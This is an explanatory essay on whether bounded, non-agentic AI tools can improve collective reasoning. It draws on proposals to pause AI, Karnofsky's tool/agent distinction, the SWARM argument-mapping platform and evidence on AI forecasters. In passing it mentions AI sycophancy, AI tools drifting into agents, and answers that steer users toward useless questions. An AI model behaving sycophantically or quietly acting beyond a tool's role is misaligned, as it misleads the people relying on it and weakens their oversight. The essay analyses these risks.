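# Can non-agentic AI tools make collective moral and strategic reasoning wiser?

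## What the question is and what counts as a bounded tool

Some people who worry about advanced AI propose that developers build only tools that people control, at least for a time, while people work out what they value and whether they want to build anything more powerful. Many AI tools would stay in use, such as translation, forecasting and software that summarizes thousands of public comments. How much could such tools improve people's thinking about those questions?

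The physicist Anthony Aguirre set out a detailed version of the proposal in *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay published by the Future of Life Institute. In its last chapter, *The choice before us*, he calls for hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at about human level, but leaves open going further "after a meaningful global dialogue". More than 900 people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, have since signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They want to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar halt, and the nonprofit AI Futures Project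 wants a delay to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Somebody has to decide when conditions like these hold. Large numbers of people hold a global dialogue or reach a scientific consensus, and they can do so well or badly. If they don't get better at it, a slowdown may only postpone a bad decision.

These proposals build on an older philosophical idea, the long reflection, a hypothetical period in which humanity, having made itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, puts off irreversible choices while it works out what is worth doing with its future. The philosopher William MacAskill described it in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). He notes that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, thought slavery justified, and infers that people today probably hold equally bad views without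 noticing. MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, a short time if humanity may last for billions of years. The philosopher Toby Ord took up the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), writing that a secure humanity would have "room to breathe" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*). Ord would spend centuries or more on the reflection, and other estimates collected in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* run to a million years. In a second 2018 interview, *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill suggested that AI systems could do moral philosophy and offer arguments, while people kept the judgment of right and wrong or handed it over only gradually. He thought it reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it.

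The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, called the idea "spectacularly bad". The EA Forum entry gives a more specific objection, which is that bringing the risk of extinction close to zero would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions people were supposed to make during the reflection. Lukas Gloor, cited at length in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), makes the related point that if careful and modest thinkers control the future, humanity has already escaped most of the bad outcomes. The danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people have any say.

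The objection about irreversible decisions seems hard to rebut. If it is right, people will have to do the most important reasoning within years or decades, while competing with one another and using whatever tools they have then, rather than leave it for a calm period of philosophy.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known account of tool AI in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why he would not recommend the institute, which worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that outperforms people in general and not just at one task. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting or ignore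 the advice.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well, whereas an agent carries out A. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible with practically all modern software.

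He distinguished this from "oracle AI", which other writers had described as either a goal-driven machine locked in a box or a machine somehow designed to want to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense has no goals of its own. It may misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately.

Two of the objections Karnofsky answered still matter. The first was that good answers require data, and gathering data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and, where more would help, recommends that people collect it. The second was that somebody will build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He granted that this might happen and concluded that the remedy was security measures against people who launch unsafe agents. That is a large concession, because it makes the safety of a tool-only world depend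 on enforcement.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern doubts that the line between tools and agents would hold even without such people, because tools tend to turn into agents. He also lists ways a system that only answers questions could go wrong. For instance, its answers might nudge users towards questions that are easy and useless.

Karnofsky was writing about software whose steps a programmer could read and rearrange. With a language model, the boundary often lies in the software around the model. A developer can have it answer one question and stop, or can run the same model in a loop with access to a browser and a bank account. Aguirre admits the difficulty in a footnote to *Engineering the future*, his chapter on tools: a very general and capable system may be hard to build in such a way that nobody can easily make it autonomous. So "tool" describes how people have set a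 system up, and the label can lapse with a change of settings. (Whether the best systems of 2026 still deserve it is a further matter.)

Aguirre instead treats AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would forbid only systems that have all three to a high degree. An auction-bidding bot would be allowed because it is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, would be allowed because it can do nothing else. Aguirre would also allow systems that combine two of the properties, but expects them to need a lot of management.

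Karnofsky rules out only autonomy; he hoped for a "tool-AGI" vastly more intelligent than its users. Aguirre rules out only the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which leaves room for some autonomous systems and for clever, general "oracles" that remain passive. The question here is narrower than either account because it excludes both autonomy and superhuman generality. A system may beat everyone at a single task, or handle most subjects about as well as a capable person, but it may not surpass people across the full range of tasks.

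A bounded tool must be limited in generality even if it takes no action, mainly because people could not check most of the reasoning of a general adviser far cleverer than they are. They would be left to decide only whether to believe it. Such an adviser would also come close to the kind of system the pause is meant to delay.

A bounded tool is an AI system that does a set task when asked, pursues no goals of its own between requests, and takes no action in the world without a person's decision. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way. Some proposals sit near the border. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes automated negotiators that bargain for each party. A negotiator that returns a draft deal for signature could, at a stretch, count as a bounded tool, but one with the power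 to commit its client could not. Forethought's "guardian angels" run in the background and warn people who are about to do something they might regret. They give these warnings without being asked, but leave the decision to the person.

Bounded tools can still do harm. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw and uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger, and a chainsaw still needs care. He expects tools to bring mass impersonation and personalised manipulation, which would damage the public reasoning that tools might otherwise help.

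### What "wiser" can mean

A tool could make collective reasoning wiser in one way without improving it in others. Suppose a government is deciding whether to lift a ban on superintelligence. Its advisers might form more accurate beliefs about facts, such as the chance that a proposed safety method fails. Officials and citizens might reach better-reasoned views about values, such as how much risk to people alive today is acceptable for the sake of people not yet born. Or the decision itself might improve, meaning that it follows from the best available facts and the values people hold on reflection. A minister with an excellent forecast and a considered moral view can still choose badly because an election is a month away.

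This distinction is separate from the one between strategic and moral reasoning. Strategic reasoning means working out, largely from facts, what is likely to happen and which action best serves given aims when others are acting too. Moral reasoning involves questioning the aims themselves.

Beliefs about facts are by far the easiest to check because they can often be compared with a ground truth, such as whether a forecast event happened. There are no agreed answers for checking values, but MacAskill's interview with 80,000 Hours suggests a partial solution, which is to look for changes that almost any moral view would count as improvements, such as greater understanding of the world, more empathy and more time to think. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that AI could help moral deliberation by showing what a principle would realistically lead to, predicting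 which procedures for deliberating would fail badly, and tracing moral disagreements to their empirical causes. Because these tasks are mostly factual, some progress on values may be open to ordinary testing, though disagreements that would persist even with full information could not be settled this way.

### Individuals and groups

Collective judgment means the beliefs and decisions that a group or society reaches through its institutions, as distinct from those of its individual members. One way to form such a judgment is deliberation, the structured exchange of reasons before a decision. Deliberation most clearly works well in small settings, and *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) describes its advocates' long struggle to scale it up.

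It is tempting to assume that if a tool makes each person's judgment better, the group's judgment must improve as well. This does not follow, and a little arithmetic with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 forecasters each estimate a probability with a typical error of 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent and lean in no particular direction. The typical error of their average is 10/√100, or 1 point. Now all of them consult the same AI adviser. Each forecaster's typical error falls to 8 points, but since they share a source, the correlation between any two people's errors rises to 0.5. The typical error of the average becomes

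8 × √(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 5.7 points.

Every forecaster has improved, but the group's forecast is more than five times worse. The loss would usually be smaller in practice, because real forecasters read the same newspapers and so are never fully independent to begin with. Even a smaller loss is worth worrying about when a few models advise nearly everyone.

Conversely, a rule that gets a good forecast to a minister may improve a government's decisions without making any individual forecaster better.

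### From output to decision

For a bounded tool to make a society's judgment wiser, four things have to happen in order:

1. The tool produces a better output than people had without it, such as a more accurate forecast or a fairer summary.
2. People reason better with that output, when they might have ignored it or believed it too readily.
3. The institution with the power to decide uses it, which is called uptake.
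4. The decision improves.

Researchers can easily test a tool's outputs by scoring its answers, but testing its effect on people's reasoning takes experiments with human subjects. Forethought suggests having people talk with an AI about a topic, then checking whether they answer questions on it better or worse than before. A tool whose own answers score well could still fail this test, for example through sycophancy, which means it tends to tell users what they already believe or want to hear.

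Adoption of these tools depends more on institutions than on software. Micah Weinberg (2026), writing for Carnegie California, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation in ways that serve democracy. Even when an institution uses a tool, its incentives may not change. Participants at a workshop covered in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* observed that AI becomes less useful on topics where people want opposing things. They also heard about citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people deliberate on a policy issue. AI may help these assemblies more by strengthening members' ability to deliberate than by increasing the number who take part, they were told.

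Losses compound across the four steps. If each step succeeds seven times in ten, given success at the one before, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in four. The question for each case below is therefore how far along the four steps the evidence extends.

Those cases cover five main functions. Argument-mapping software shows which claims support or oppose which others, so a group can find the weak points in its reasoning. AI forecasters put probabilities on future events. AI critics look for doubtful premises and neglected objections in moral arguments. Machine translation lets people with no common language deliberate together. Consultation software collects the views of many people and condenses them into a form that officials or participants can read and act on.

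## Argument mapping and structured reasoning: the SWARM platform

In an argument map, each box holds one claim, and an arrow runs from each reason to the claim it supports. Tim van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, traces the method to the nineteenth century, though it became popular only recently, once software made the maps less tedious to draw.

Suppose a government has banned the training of AI systems above a certain size, and a minister wants to renew the ban for five years. She says that nobody yet knows how to control a larger system, and that most citizens support the ban. To map her argument, a colleague puts the conclusion at the top and the reasons under it, then asks what else would have to be true for each reason to count. Part of the result might look like this:

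- Claim: The government should renew the ban for five years.
  - Reason: Nobody yet knows how to control a larger system.
    - Hidden premise: Researchers can make progress on control while the ban lasts.
      - Objection: They need to experiment on larger systems, which the ban forbids.
  - Reason: Most citizens support the ban.

The minister never stated the hidden premise, and a different one would also fit. She may mean that a ban buys time for research, or only that nobody should build something nobody can control. The objection is serious on the first reading and irrelevant on the second, so it would be worth asking her which she meant before arguing further. Much of the value of mapping probably comes from questions like this.

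However, a map doesn't determine how much weight each reason should get. Two ministers could accept every box above and still disagree about the ban because one of them gives more weight to public opinion. A map can help people find where they disagree on questions of value, but they still have to decide what to do about the disagreement.

### Teaching people to map arguments

Most of the evidence on mapping comes from university courses. A typical exercise gives students a short text and asks them to draw its argument, which even philosophers can find hard. Van Gelder collected 26 studies, many of them unpublished, in which students took a critical-thinking test at the start and end of a one-semester course that used mapping. Because the tests differed, he expressed each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. The average gain was about 0.7 overall and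 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the central activity, students did plenty of homework and instructors were highly proficient.

These gains look large, since a semester at college seems to add only about 0.11 by itself. But the pooled figures compare students' scores before and after a course, and subtracting 0.11 corrects only roughly for the effect of college, because that number comes from other students who took other tests. Van Gelder acknowledges that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to either a mapping course or a similar course without mapping.

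A 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues pooled a much larger body of research on teaching critical thinking by any method. It found an average effect of 0.30 across 341 studies, according to TUM Clearing House's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*. This means that a student who received the teaching would outscore one who did not about 60% of the time. The studies include both experiments and quasi-experiments, which compare groups without randomly assigning people to them.

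The 0.7 figure is a before-and-after gain, while 0.30 comes from research with comparison groups, so the two don't show that mapping works more than twice as well as ordinary teaching. *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking* (Hitchcock, 2017) reports the largest improvements mainly in courses that focus on computer-assisted mapping. But it cites two meta-analyses suggesting that the best method may be a specially trained instructor who teaches critical thinking within an ordinary subject, with discussion and coaching. Students in mapping courses may have benefited more from the practice and feedback than from the diagrams.

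One small trial makes this suspicion hard to dismiss. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011) describes an eight-week experiment with 81 psychology undergraduates. One group learned mapping, another learned to write hierarchical outlines, and a third was the control group. The mapping group did better than the control group on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group did better than the control group on analysis and inductive reasoning. The mapping and outlining groups did not differ significantly, but one method could still be better, because a trial with about 27 students in each group would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more often than not. The abstract describes the students as "allocated" to the groups, without specifying whether this was random.

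The evidence has not become much firmer since. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument diagrams in higher education, still describes robust evidence as scarce and large controlled experiments as few. Taking a test also differs greatly from making a policy decision. Officials who decide about an AI ban argue in groups, with incomplete evidence and no answer key.

### CREATE and its four systems

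American intelligence agencies have funded a more direct test with professional analysts. IARPA, the research arm of US intelligence, wanted software that would help scattered teams assess evidence together, find gaps in it and challenge one another's assumptions. Its CREATE programme (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) aimed to combine crowds with structured analytic techniques, which are fixed procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The University of Melbourne's *Making big sense of big data* reports that more than US$100 million was allocated to this research.

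*Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes the four university teams that entered when CREATE began in January 2017. Monash University's system, BARD, had groups build Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Syracuse University set out to test which existing techniques worked best, with users working alone. George Mason University built Co-Arg, in effect an argument map with probabilities. The University of Melbourne's entry, which van Gelder helped to lead, was SWARM (Smartly-assembled Wiki-style Argument Marshalling).

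Co-Arg shows what formal mapping can add and where it can go wrong. In one training example, the hypothesis is that a fictional sect named Hakka has chemical weapons, which would require expertise, materials and money. A source with a good record reports that one member has a chemistry degree. The user judges it "very likely" that the report is true, and "likely" that a sect with such a member has the expertise. The software carries the lower rating up the diagram and rates the claim about expertise "likely", which Co-Arg defines as 55–70%.

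This rule is easy to learn, but it can mislead. Where a conclusion requires several claims to be true together, Co-Arg again takes the lowest rating. If expertise, materials and money each have a 60% chance, and the three are independent, the chance that Hakka has all of them is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%.

Co-Arg would still call it "likely". Analysts could fill in every box carefully and come away badly overconfident.

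An independent evaluation team from the forecasting company Good Judgment and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory tested the four systems alongside two simple alternatives that used Google Docs. Volunteers chose a system for each problem they received, which makes the comparison hard to interpret because more able or motivated people may have preferred certain systems. Training also complicated the comparison, since volunteers had only a couple of hours to learn the formal methods behind BARD and Co-Arg, whereas SWARM needed hardly any instruction.

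IARPA kept only SWARM for the second phase, according to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, the Melbourne group's own account. It therefore dropped both systems that required formal diagrams and continued with one in which people mostly write prose and criticise each other's drafts.

### How SWARM works

The screen has three panes, one for the problem, one for drafts and resources, and one for chat. There is also a "lens kit" of techniques that users can consult, such as listing alternative hypotheses. The central procedure is "Contending Analyses", which Pursuit's *Crowdsourcing security intelligence* (2018) and Hunt Lab describe in similar terms:

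1. Any member of the team can post a draft analysis of the problem.
2. Other members rate the drafts on several criteria and leave comments, and some add useful material.
3. Authors refine their drafts, and the better-rated ones rise to the top.
4. The team votes for the most promising draft.
5. A core group turns it into the final report, borrowing good ideas from the drafts that lost, while others review and edit.

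SWARM's designers drew partly on how honeybee swarms choose a new home. Scouts inspect many sites at once and dance longer for the better ones, and the swarm picks the best site about nine times in ten. In intelligence agencies, by contrast, one analyst or a small team often writes a draft, colleagues suggest revisions, and the discussion stays close to the first approach anyone thought of.

SWARM lets people work under pseudonyms, so that a junior member's draft can win on its merits. Van Gelder told GCN (2017), a publication for government officials, that the main objective "is not rational consensus". He wanted a well-reasoned analysis, which he thought required continuing disagreement.

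Having several drafts helps only if they differ, and they may not if everyone reads the first one before starting their own. Boicu and colleagues ran into this problem with Co-Arg. Some participants complained that whoever started first had framed the question for everyone else, so the designers told users to think about the problem alone before joining in. The same concern applies to 100 forecasters who all consult one adviser.

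Saletta, Kruger and colleagues (2020), in *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis*, followed 34 trainee analysts from an Australian government agency through an exercise in two teams of 17. Each team had to recommend whether to hold, release or watch each of four suspects in the bombing of a ministry in Kalukistan, a fictional Central Asian country, based on incomplete evidence. In the chat, analysts kept proposing brief stories about who might have done what and why, then checking them against the evidence and rival stories. Saletta and colleagues did not measure whether this improved the reports. But if people do much of their reasoning in stories, that may help explain why it is hard to teach them to use software that makes them set out their reasoning in boxes.

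### Did the analysts reason better?

The main result comes from *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020), which compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports the analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods and tools. The platform reports were better reasoned by 1.37 standard deviations (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores). If scores follow a bell curve, a platform report picked at random would score higher than an ordinary one about 83% of the time.

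This is a very large effect by the standards of research on reasoning, and the participants were working analysts rather than students. But SWARM's own developers obtained the result, with funding from the US intelligence office that oversees IARPA, and they call it "early support" for the approach. Hunt Lab says that analysis improved by over one standard deviation "in the right conditions" in its tests during the first phase of CREATE, which suggests that the gain was smaller in other conditions.

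It is unclear what caused the improvement. Analysts on the platform could write competing drafts, rate each other's work, use pseudonyms and consult a kit of techniques. They may also have tried harder because the exercise was new. An agency that copied only one of the platform's features might get little of the benefit.

A "better-reasoned" report also need not reach a true conclusion. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) used problems with known answers and found that expert raters preferred the argument behind the more accurate answer 74.4% of the time. That is well above chance, but the raters still preferred the argument behind the less accurate answer about a quarter of the time.

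The developers also wanted to know whether members of the public could match professionals. In the 2018 Challenge, they planned to set teams from Australian organisations with intelligence functions against public teams on four problems. They had recruited earlier public teams through Facebook. The members had little training and had never met, yet Pursuit describes some of their reports as "quite exceptional". After the large tests, van Gelder said in the University of Melbourne's *Crowd power makes sense of the unfathomable* that public teams had produced some of the best work, but he didn't say they were better on average. People who work on invented intelligence problems in their spare time are also unlikely to be typical citizens.

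IARPA suggests that such platforms could also serve science, law and policy. Moral questions may be the hardest to extend them to. When a team rates drafts about which suspect planted a bomb, members can set aside their preferences and look at the evidence. If the drafts were about how much risk to impose on future generations, members might give high marks to the ones they agreed with, and the vote would then pick the majority's opinion. A team could reduce this problem by asking members for the best case for each side and leaving the choice to someone else.

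### From platform to government

SWARM's most public use came in April 2020, when roughly 100 researchers from eight leading Australian universities used it to work out what might happen if the government relaxed its COVID-19 social distancing rules. They took three weeks, and their report, "Roadmap to Recovery", went to the health minister and the chief medical officer at the end of the month.

IARPA gives the report as an example of CREATE's value. It shows that a large group can use the platform on a real and urgent problem, which has not been shown for most structured reasoning tools. But IARPA's account ends with the report's delivery, and a minister can ignore a report or cite it to support a decision already made. IARPA also gives no comparison, such as a report by similar researchers who shared documents by email, so it is impossible to tell how much SWARM contributed.

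By then CREATE had ended. It was planned to run for four and a half years but stopped in February 2020, almost a year and a half early. The platform was still running two months later, when the researchers finished their report. The Melbourne team had also founded the Hunt Laboratory for Intelligence Research, which planned to charge organisations for putting their questions to the public as prize challenges.

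Routine use inside agencies was harder to achieve. In *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams*, Wright (2020) tested SWARM in a small pilot in an Australian government workplace and then in a larger competition. Teams found it broadly helpful but weaker on accountability, efficiency and communication. Wright concluded that technical and cultural problems prevented agencies from adopting it as a working tool without further research, and he saw more immediate promise in training. The Hunt Lab helped him and van Gelder was one of his supervisors, so he had little reason to be biased against the platform. His conclusion is also consistent with a problem with anonymity, since a pseudonym protects a junior analyst who disagrees with the boss, but an agency usually wants to know who is responsible for a judgment.

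### Language models as mapmakers

People did nearly all the reasoning on SWARM. A language model could take over some of it, and might ease a shortage that van Gelder identified in 2015. Good mapping courses need instructors who can check students' maps, and there are few of them, so he hoped for automated feedback. A model could read the minister's speech, propose a map, suggest what she had left unsaid and then stop. It would be a bounded tool, because the user could redraw the map or throw it away.

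The accuracy of such maps would be hard to score. A researcher can check whether the model found the minister's conclusion and her two stated reasons, but two unstated premises fit her argument, and competent people could choose either. If the model supplies only the premise about research, readers will think the objection defeats her argument. A good tool would offer both premises or tell the user to ask the minister which one she meant.

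The teaching studies are a poor guide to what would happen if software drew the maps. Students in those courses drew the maps themselves, and gains were largest where they did the most mapping. If they benefit from the effort of finding the argument, software that does this for them may remove the benefit. *Charting the field* can't settle this, since its database search dates from February 2024 and so missed later work on language models. A committee with a week to decide may only need its members to reason better with the map in front of them, whether or not they become better reasoners. To test that, researchers could give one group a policy paper with a model-built map and another group the same paper with an ordinary summary, then compare how often each group notices a planted flaw. They should also plant a false premise in the map to find out whether people believe it more readily when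 it appears there.

Software that grades arguments has a different weakness. Marcoci and colleagues trained a statistical model on measurable features of the wording in their collection of arguments, and its predictions correlated highly with the accuracy of the answers. But the people who wrote those arguments weren't writing for a machine. A language model can imitate the wording of a careful argument without reasoning carefully, so a grader of this kind would need to be tested again on text that language models had written or polished.

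## AI forecasters and strategic judgment

Experts can rate the reasoning in a SWARM report, but they may never learn whether its conclusions were right. Forecasts are easier to check. Suppose the minister with the AI ban wants to know how likely a second country is to pass the same ban within a year. An AI forecaster can give her a probability, and a year later she will know whether one did.

A single forecast reveals little, though. If the forecaster said 30% and the second country did pass the ban, 30% may still have been a sensible estimate. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

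Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect record scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are two invented records on the same four questions:

| Did it happen? | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
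| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| No | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.095** | | **0.204** |

The bold forecaster came closer on three questions out of four but has the worse score, because the penalty for one confident mistake was larger than the penalties for all the cautious forecaster's errors combined. The rule also rewards honesty, since someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect the best score by saying 70%.

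### How an AI forecaster works

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs in enough detail to follow. On the minister's question, a system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. Somebody writes a precise question, with a deadline and a definition of what counts as "the same ban".
2. Several copies of a language model search the news separately. Each chooses its next query in light of what it has already found.
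3. Each copy looks for a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, such as how often one country copied another's technology ban within a year. It then adjusts for what is special about this case.
4. Each copy drafts its reasoning and a probability.
5. A supervisor model reads the drafts, picks out the points on which they disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and produces one probability.
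6. A statistical formula corrects that probability for known biases.

Several drafts are necessary because single runs are unstable. One run may miss a key article or use the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues found that having another model read and weigh all the drafts did worse than taking a simple average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The model did better when they told it to look for disagreements between the drafts and check the facts behind them.

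The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%, such as perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. A simple correction is to square the odds. A forecast of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or about 94%, while a forecast of 50% is unchanged. Bridgewater's system uses a more flexible version called Platt scaling.

Scott Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, follows one forecast from start to finish. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. Starting its own subagents puts it near the border between tool and agent, though its only output is a forecast. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources.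 Its main reason was that several unlikely things would all have to go right, since more than 200 viruses cause colds and many people wouldn't bother with a daily nasal spray. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with an excellent record gave 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can check until 2040.

### The accuracy record

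The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone whose record in forecasting tournaments is among the most accurate. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared superforecasters with language models using ForecastBench, a benchmark they help to run. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Software generates half of them from public data, such as whether the Philippines will see more riots next month than in an average month of the past year. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet can be read as a probability. Because entrants answer different sets of questions, the organisers adjust each Brier score for question difficulty.

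The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over that baseline and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. The median forecast of ordinary members of the public fell from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in model scores and expected models to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

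The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI models had probably already matched superforecasters on that benchmark. A system from the company Cassi AI led the models and was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the top systems and superforecasters (the p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41), but, as with the small trial of argument mapping, there may be too little data to reveal one. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

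AI forecasters have also competed directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. The hundreds of entrants had forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether American states would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

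A single cup is weak evidence about who forecasts best, because it has only about fifty questions and luck matters a great deal. Preseen's bot, for example, came third in the spring and was 40th partway through the summer. The people who enter are also not necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus (2026) separately compares AI with professional forecasters it selects. The professionals were still ahead in February, and Metaculus projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI forecasters are probably now close to the best individual people, and it is hard to say which are ahead.

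In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten considers two possibilities. People may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case AI forecasters will level off at about the human standard, or AI may go far beyond it. He thinks the second is about 70% likely. If AI levels off instead, its main benefits will be lower prices and faster forecasts. A human superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. That would still help a ministry, which could get forecasts on 50 options instead of one.

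### An old baseline and a visible price

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the parity claim. The firm has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right on its main point, which is that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters normally work in teams, which did better than individuals in randomised trials.

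The institute had acknowledged that its baseline was old and promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. The Metaculus Cup also partly addresses the objection, because AI and human forecasters predicted the same events in the same months. But the cup didn't include teams of superforecasters, so AI may have caught up only with people who were forecasting at a disadvantage.

Good Judgment also asks whether the machines are really forecasting. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price with each market question. In 2025 GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, which suggests that it mostly copied them. (Good Judgment says the Financial Times found something similar in July 2026, when an AI system matched the market on American interest-rate decisions while relying heavily on trackers of market prices.)

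*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, examines how much ForecastBench's entrants add to the market price. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than they would have done by submitting the price unchanged. Only two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, seemed to beat it. But about 90 entries might plausibly have been neither better nor worse than the price, and chance alone would make about two of those look better. After the standard correction for running many tests, no entry reliably beat the price.

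Dominus still takes the two exceptions seriously because others had publicly singled them out before the analysis, so they were not lucky finds from a long list. I think that if either has an edge over the market, it is small, and the humans' edge is no bigger than the machine's.

An AI forecaster can be worth consulting even if it doesn't beat a prediction market. Alur and colleagues report that their system did slightly worse than the market price on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, but that combining the two did better than the price alone. Because they tested their own system, other researchers should repeat the test.

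Most of the minister's questions have no prediction market. ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price, and Dominus compared the results on an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. The models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. They had no search tools, so a system like Cassi's might do much better. Still, a high score on questions with a market is poor evidence of how well a forecaster would do without one.

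### What a forecaster loses without scaffolds

ForecastBench keeps two leaderboards. The Baseline board tests language models on their own, while the Tournament board allows scaffolds, meaning software around the model that lets it search, compare drafts or consult other models. The gap between the boards overstates how much accuracy people would give up by insisting on simple tools without scaffolds, because Baseline entrants also don't get the market price, which by itself improved the basic models' scores by more than 16 points.

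*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, cites a Metaculus estimate that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. A later post on the same blog puts the lead of specialised forecasters over ordinary chatbots at about six months. A government that refused scaffolds could therefore catch up by waiting for better models, unless a pause stopped the models from improving.

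A non-agentic forecaster could probably still search the news and compare drafts, since these steps can improve a forecast without giving the system any power to act on it. Forecasting may be one of the tasks where being non-agentic limits an AI least, because the output is only a number and some reasons.

### Do people forecast better with AI help?

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

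Compared with the control group, participants using the stronger model made errors that were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one. That is odd because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, confused many participants and distorted the averages. Without it, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one. Perhaps any discussion of numbers makes people think harder, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the trial did not isolate the cause. The trial also had no group without AI.

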